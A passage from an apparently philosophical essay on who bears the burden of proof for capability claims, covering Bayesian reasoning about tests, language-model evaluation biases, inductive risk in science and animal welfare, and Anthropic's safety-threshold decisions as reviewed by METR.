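- It lacks the capacity, and got through a sound test: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.01 ≈ 0.007.

Dividing each figure by the total, about 0.187, gives a 48 per cent chance that the machine has the capacity. The chance that the test was poor has also risen, from 20 per cent to about 58. The critic is right to trust his test less, but he should also be almost five times as confident that the machine has the capacity. He is evading the result if he changes only his opinion of the test.

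He can justify a further change by finding out how the machine passed. The medical study did this by removing information that should have been necessary to answer without a shortcut. He can then set a new test that rules out the shortcut and say beforehand what a pass would mean. If he finds no shortcut and the machine passes several different tests, he can't keep assuming that each test was poor.

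The accusation of moving the goalposts applies only to someone who had earlier accepted the Turing test. Gilestro acknowledges that many philosophers denied that passing the test was sufficient long before any machine passed it. Maudlin's look-up table is a version of an objection from that time, so he isn't changing his criterion when he raises it now. A whole field can seem to keep changing its mind when different critics are defending different criteria that they have held for years.

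### Judging a model by human standards

A critic who has to test a machine fairly also needs to know how to interpret its failures. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, distinguish performance, which is how well a system does on a task, from competence, which is what it could do under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a nervous student may perform badly despite having it. Researchers readily accept that a language model can succeed without competence. Millière and Rathkopf think they too often forget that it can also fail despite having competence, and call this mistake auxiliary oversight.

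One way to test a model's grammar is to ask it which is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared this method with checking which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. The second method often gave better results. A model may therefore follow a grammatical rule that it can't reliably apply when asked for a verdict, as many people do in their native language.

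Test conditions can also favour one side. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than models on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better. This is convincing because he removed the suspected obstacle and performance improved, as it did when Griffin and Galambos unplugged their bats' ears.

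Some models fail because they haven't done enough computation. In one exercise, someone putting glow sticks in jars has to buy larger jars because something was too big, and the model has to identify what it was. An experimental model at first favoured the jars. When researchers let it run for more steps, without changing the model or the question, it favoured the glow sticks.

People who believe in a machine's ability can misuse this argument. Von Osten said that Hans might fail as a prank, which also separated performance from competence. If a believer can always blame a failure on the conditions, his claim is as hard to refute as the claim that the machine lacks some essence. He should name the obstacle that caused the failure and predict what will happen when someone removes it.

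A dispute about analogies shows how this might work. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that models could solve puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (MNQ) as well as people. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse, which suggested that they had no general grasp of analogy. Webb's group answered that the new puzzles required counting letters, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python program. To test this, an experimenter could supply the tool and first check that the model can count positions in the shuffled alphabet. If it can count but still can't solve the puzzles, Lewis and Mitchell have the better explanation.

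Millière and Rathkopf also warn against mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a successful system lacks a capacity if it doesn't work as people do. Da Pelo's memory limit would be an example if someone used it to judge whether a system can reason, instead of how closely it resembles people. A critic might answer that human minds are the only clear examples we have of thinking in language, so we have no other standard. Millière and Rathkopf agree that we have to start with human abilities, but only as a guide to what to look for. A model that uses an unfamiliar method can still add, provided the method works on sums it has never seen, so perfect answers to a memorised list of sums aren't enough.

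## Do the cost of error and access to evidence change the allocation?

People often have to act on a capability claim before the evidence has settled it. A clinic may have to decide whether to rely on a dog that seems to smell cancer, and an AI company may have to decide whether to release a model that might help someone make a weapon. Believing a false claim and dismissing a true one cause different kinds of harm, and philosophers call the risk of harm from either mistake inductive risk. One side may also have much better access to the evidence, as when a company keeps records that outsiders can't search. The harm from a mistake and unequal access to evidence can each be a reason to put the burden of proof on one side, however probable the claim is.

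### How sure is sure enough?

Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid judging how bad a mistake would be. Their work includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses, and because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, they must decide when they have enough. We would want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison, but could be less sure that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

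We can calculate how sure we need to be from the costs of the two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true. Let *A* be the cost of a false acceptance, which means acting on the claim when it is false, and *R* the cost of a false rejection, which means not acting on it when it is true. We assume that a correct decision costs nothing. If we act, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *A*, and if we don't, it is *p* × *R*. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

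(1 − *p*) × *A* < *p* × *R*,

which we can rearrange as

*p* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *R*).

Suppose tests have left us 80 per cent sure that a dog can smell a certain cancer. A clinic could use the dog as an extra check, scanning any patient the dog picks out as well as those the doctors would have scanned anyway. If the dog can't smell the cancer, the clinic wastes some scans. If it can and the clinic doesn't use it, some cancers go unnoticed. Or the clinic could replace its ordinary tests with the dog, which would save money if the dog is good and lead to deaths if it isn't.

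| Use of the dog | Cost of false acceptance | Cost of false rejection | Use the dog if the probability is above | Expected cost of using it at 80% | Expected cost of not using it at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra check | 1 | 3 | 25% | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Replacement for other tests | 19 | 1 | 95% | 3.8 | 0.8 |

The clinic should use the dog as an extra check but not as a replacement. The probability that the dog can smell cancer is 80 per cent in both rows, because the consequences of a mistake change only the threshold for acting. A doctor who says "the dog can't do it" because a mistake would be dangerous, or a patient who says it can because the scans are harmless, has confused the probability with the threshold.

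The burden falls on whoever says that the dog has the ability if the threshold is above 50 per cent, and on whoever denies it if the threshold is below 50 per cent. To stop the clinic using the dog as an extra check, a sceptic would have to bring the probability down from 80 per cent to below 25. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, as in most civil cases. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a criminal court should require a 90 per cent probability of guilt.

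The clinic may also be able to test the dog again before deciding whether to replace the other tests. Without another test, its best choice has an expected cost of 0.8, so a trial that settled the question with certainty would be worth up to 0.8 to the clinic.

One objection to Rudner is that the scientist should report the 80 per cent and let the clinic weigh the consequences of a mistake. He replied that anyone who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the right probability, and so has made the same kind of decision. He is right, but this does little to weaken the objection, because a small error in the estimate would rarely change what the clinic should do, and a scientist can report a range. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists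 who advise governments, partly because of how they have to report their results. For example, an adviser who may answer only "likely" or "unlikely" has to round her estimate, and she may round it differently depending on which mistake would be worse.

### Borderline slides

Some of these decisions come long before anyone reports a probability. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas discusses a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and then examined the rats' livers for tumours. Pathologists re-examined the slides from the female rats in 1980 for the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three examinations of the same slides produced three different tumour counts. In 1990 the seven pathologists couldn't agree and settled the doubtful cases by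 majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that count.

A pathologist who calls every borderline slide of rat liver healthy will miss some cancers, and regulators may then allow too much dioxin. Calling them all cancerous may make industry pay for needless precautions. Douglas argues that pathologists should weigh these consequences, because nobody who uses their results later will know that they made a choice. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would usually help, but the higher doses visibly damaged the livers in other ways, so the pathologists could tell which rats had received them.

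She doesn't think values can replace evidence. She follows the philosopher Carl Hempel, who coined the term "inductive risk" and held that a value judgment can't count for or against a hypothesis. For example, a pathologist who sees a tumour because she wants stricter rules has made a mistake.

Pathologists could report the borderline slides as a third group, as Pfungst did with his doubtful tests of Clever Hans. A regulator could then calculate the cancer rate with those slides counted as cancer and again with them counted as not cancer. Someone would still have to decide which slides are borderline, but much less of the decision would be hidden in the count.

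Researchers also choose how strong a result must be before they call it statistically significant. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed effects. Reducing both requires a better experiment, such as a larger one. Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a two-year cancer study of just 200 rats. The Dow study had 50 female rats at each dose. If the lowest dose gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, it would have added half a case to that group on average, too few to detect. People who want to allow that dose therefore can't treat the lack of a significant result as strong evidence that it is safe, just as the man who rarely goes to concerts can't conclude much from never having heard a pianist play twelve-tone music from memory.

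### Pain and puzzles

The philosopher Jonathan Birch applied inductive risk to animal minds in *Animal Cognition and Human Values* (2018). Scientists who advise on animal welfare have to say whether an animal has a certain mental state, knowing that their answer will affect how people treat it. Birch considers two cases, pain and cognitive enrichment, and tentatively proposes setting the burden of proof where it produces the greatest expected welfare.

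Suppose we think there is a 30 per cent chance that a species of crab feels pain, and that boiling a crab that feels pain is nine times as bad as needlessly stunning one that doesn't. Stunning is then justified if the chance of pain is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 per cent, so cooks should stun their crabs. A zoologist could follow this rule in her kitchen and still write in a journal that the crabs probably don't feel pain, without contradicting herself.

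Cognitive enrichment means giving captive animals mental challenges, such as a puzzle they must solve to get food. The animals may be bored if a keeper wrongly assumes they can't solve puzzles, but frustrated and hungry if he wrongly assumes they can, so giving them the benefit of the doubt isn't always kinder. If both mistakes are equally bad, he should introduce the puzzle only if the animals are more likely than not to be able to solve it. He can lower that threshold by leaving some ordinary food beside the puzzle. If this makes wrongly assuming they can solve it only a quarter as bad, the threshold falls from 50 per cent to 20.

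Birch's proposal helps with a problem that Morgan's Canon leaves open. Someone who follows the Canon may reasonably refuse to say that crabs feel pain until the evidence improves, but the cook still has to decide what to do tonight. The hard part is agreeing on how bad each error would be. Our ratio of nine compares a crab's pain with a cook's trouble, and nobody has a reliable way of measuring both on the same scale. But if the probability that crabs feel pain is 30 per cent, stunning them is the better choice at any ratio above about 2.3, so people can disagree a good deal about the ratio and still agree to stun the crabs.

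### Publishing a surprising result

The report that honeybees can add and subtract started an argument about whether journals should require stronger evidence before publishing surprising results. In *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence?* the psychologist Richard Shiffrin, who was sceptical about the bees, says that Sagan's maxim applies to establishing a claim, which usually takes many further experiments. He would be more lenient about first publication, accepting many false leads to get a few important discoveries. He fears that a strict rule would fill journals with what people already believe.

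E.-J. Wagenmakers replies that journals generally want a strong claim, that many extraordinary claims turn out to be false, and that false ones are almost impossible to remove from the literature. He gives the example of the 1998 study linking vaccination with autism, which continued to do harm after the journal retracted it. He also cites a project that repeated 31 studies from a leading social psychology journal. Thirty of the original studies had found a statistically significant effect, but only six of the repeats did.

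Much of this is a disagreement about how much harm each kind of error does. If chasing a false result does one unit of harm and suppressing a true one does twenty, a journal should print anything with more than about a 5 per cent chance of being true. The threshold would be far higher for a claim that might stop parents vaccinating their children. Shiffrin accepts that results with an immediate effect on society are exceptions, but doesn't want the general rule to depend on them. A journal could easily set a low threshold for claims about bees and a higher one for claims about vaccines.

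Shiffrin also thinks that a false result does little harm because other scientists ignore most unlikely claims. Joachim Vandekerckhove points out that we don't know this. Other scientists may have tried to repeat a result, failed, and not published the failure, in which case the false result wasted a great deal of their effort. He also objects that if journals choose experiments by how striking the results are, the published results no longer represent what such experiments usually find, whether the rules are strict or lenient.

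Jonathon Crystal describes a case in which leniency worked. In 2007 he and Allison Foote published evidence that rats have metacognition. Other researchers then built a simple model that produced much the same results without metacognition. Crystal ran the model himself and changed his mind. Demanding data from more rats might not have exposed the mistake, because the rats' behaviour may well have been real. Someone had to see the results and think of another explanation.

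A strict rule also requires someone to decide which claims are extraordinary. Marco Zorzi found the bees' arithmetic interesting but not extraordinary, because he had already worked on simple neural networks that develop number skills. Mary Murphy adds that people rate the same study summary higher when it carries a man's name. Shiffrin agrees with her that a strict rule would probably make such biases worse, since editors would have to make finer judgments about whether the evidence was sufficient.

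Richard Morey's suggestion seems the best in the discussion. He suggests that researchers publish the methods and results of all their experiments as plain reports, and make broad claims only when they bring many results together. A report that 14 bees chose the right picture about two-thirds of the time does little harm even if the result was a fluke. The claim that bees can do arithmetic needs much better evidence, and under Morey's system nobody would have to make it to publish the result.

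### Who has the records?

Lawyers have long considered costs when deciding who should bear a burden. *Understanding Evidence* (2018), the American textbook we used for the self-defence example, gives three main reasons for placing one: policy, probabilities and possession of the evidence. Most people are sane, so an accused person who claims insanity must produce some evidence of it. The accused must also produce the first evidence of self-defence, because he was there and knows what happened. What he must prove differs between the two defences for policy reasons. In U.S. federal courts, the prosecution must disprove self-defence beyond reasonable doubt, but the accused must prove insanity by clear and convincing evidence.

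Hay (1997), in *Allocating the Burden of Proof*, treats the allocation as a problem of keeping down the total cost of gathering evidence and reaching wrong verdicts. He first supposes that people always know whether they are in the right and that every dispute goes to trial. Nobody would then bring a bad case, so the cheapest rule would be to presume that every plaintiff was right and make the defendant prove otherwise. In reality, plaintiffs may be unsure of their case, or may know it is bad and hope that the defendant will pay them to drop it.

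By the same reasoning, we might take a capability claim on trust if claimants gained nothing from false claims. But a company can benefit from the publicity around an announcement even if it has to withdraw the claim a week later, so we have good reason to ask for the evidence first.

Hay finds that a party should be less likely to bear the burden if it is probably right, would find the evidence expensive to produce, or has a lot at stake, or if a mistake against it would do great harm. For example, someone who looks after another person's goods usually has to explain how they got damaged, because the owner wasn't there.

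AI companies are in much the same position as the person looking after the goods. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4 on a private mixture that included public web pages, data from other companies and paid contractors, conversations from users who had agreed to this, and data it had generated itself. A critic who suspects that the model copied an answer can't search most of this, but Anthropic can. Elchanan Mossel's demand for searchable data therefore has a legal parallel, which doesn't depend on his philosophy of science.

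But the parallel supports only a burden of production. The critic should first give some sign of copying, such as the same odd notation in both proofs, and the company should then search its data and report what it finds. If it refuses, we may hold that against it to some extent. Suppose we think there is a 20 per cent chance that the model copied. A company whose search would clear it stays silent 40 per cent of the time, perhaps to protect trade secrets, and one whose search would embarrass it stays silent 90 per cent of the time. Silence then raises the probability of copying to

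(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.36.

If all companies kept quiet whatever they found, silence would tell us nothing.

A critic who accuses the company of deliberate fraud takes on a heavier burden of proof. Hay explains that courts make the accuser prove fraud, probably in part because the accused may lose a reputation worth far more than the sum in dispute. Asking whether the answer was in the training data threatens the company's reputation much less, so a critic can reasonably ask on weaker grounds.

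Hay also notes that when courts make the parties share their documents, the difference in access may disappear, and with it the reason for shifting the burden. AI companies sometimes do this on a smaller scale by letting one outsider see what the public can't. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data and staff to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence METR had found most informative, at Anthropic's request. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to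 go faster.

His second reason is that publishing the evidence could increase the danger METR was investigating, a risk that Hay's courts seldom face. The arrangement is still much better than the company's word alone, because METR could form its own conclusions and had the right to say whether they depended on anything the public couldn't see. But readers have received testimony instead of evidence, so they must ask of METR what Hume asked of any witness. They also have to allow for METR's own uncertainty, because it says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

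### Assuming a dangerous capability

Companies usually have to prove what their models can do, but safety policy may instead require them to prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Anthropic's policy names certain capabilities of this kind, including the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic must apply stronger protections if a model has reached that threshold, or if the company hasn't yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it.

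Our formula explains why a rule like this can make sense. Here, falsely accepting the capability claim means applying the protections needlessly. If leaving out needed protections would be 99 times as bad as applying them needlessly, the company should apply them whenever there is more than a 1 per cent chance that the model has the capability. Access to evidence also supports the rule, because the company has the model and the test results.

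In May 2025 the company followed this rule when it released Claude Opus 4. It had judged the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better on tests related to such weapons, and some of the outside experts who tried to misuse it found it unlike anything they had tested. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company hadn't determined whether the model needed the stronger protections but couldn't rule out that it did. The company added a second set of models to block dangerous answers about biological weapons, along with measures to prevent theft, and said it might later remove these protections if they proved unnecessary.

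These protections used extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. A rule that assumed every danger until someone disproved it would be unworkable, because nobody can rule out every possibility. But a model can meet the standard of "sufficiently far below", as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

People may mistake such a rule for a finding. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* says the company announced that Opus 4 was "reaching ASL-3", the name of the stronger protections, and then reports that the company hadn't determined whether the model required them. A reader who stopped after the first statement would think that Anthropic had found the capability. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the article, a commenter asks how a model that has reached the level differs from one that the company treats as if it had. The difference is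 like that between a convicted prisoner and one awaiting trial, who may both be in a cell even though a court has found only the first guilty.

We can estimate how much an outsider should learn from the decision. Suppose she thought there was a 5 per cent chance that Opus 4 had the capability. She expects a careful company to apply the protections to every model that has it, and to half of the models that don't. The announcement should then raise her estimate to

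0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.095,

or just under 10 per cent. The more cautious the company, the less its precautions tell us. The test results and the experts' remarks are much better evidence, and she should pay more attention to those.

A decision in November 2026 is even easier to misread, because it rested on a forecast. Another threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI improves. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a financial filing of 10 November in which the company said it had met this threshold, judging by its expectations for future models and its "overall rate of progress". The company explicitly contrasted this basis with what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had said of its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model met the threshold, though it wasn't certain. As Zinner points out, both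 statements can be true, since the filing was about where the company expects its research to go and the earlier statement was about a particular model.

Outsiders who had seen more of the evidence thought the company might already have passed such a point. In May, METR had reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that the report, which relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions, didn't adequately support its conclusion. This meant that the company hadn't met its burden of proof, though its conclusion could still have been right. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

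In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and that AI probably caused most of the increase. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

Whether this is right depends partly on whether the threshold counts the overall pace of research or only AI's contribution to it. If the pace has exactly doubled and AI is responsible for 60 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of 1.6, which would fall short if only AI's contribution counts. The lower end of METR's range would fall short on either reading. Anthropic could reasonably act on its forecast without waiting for a better measurement, but anyone who cites the filing as proof that AI has already doubled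 the pace of research is making a claim the company carefully avoided.
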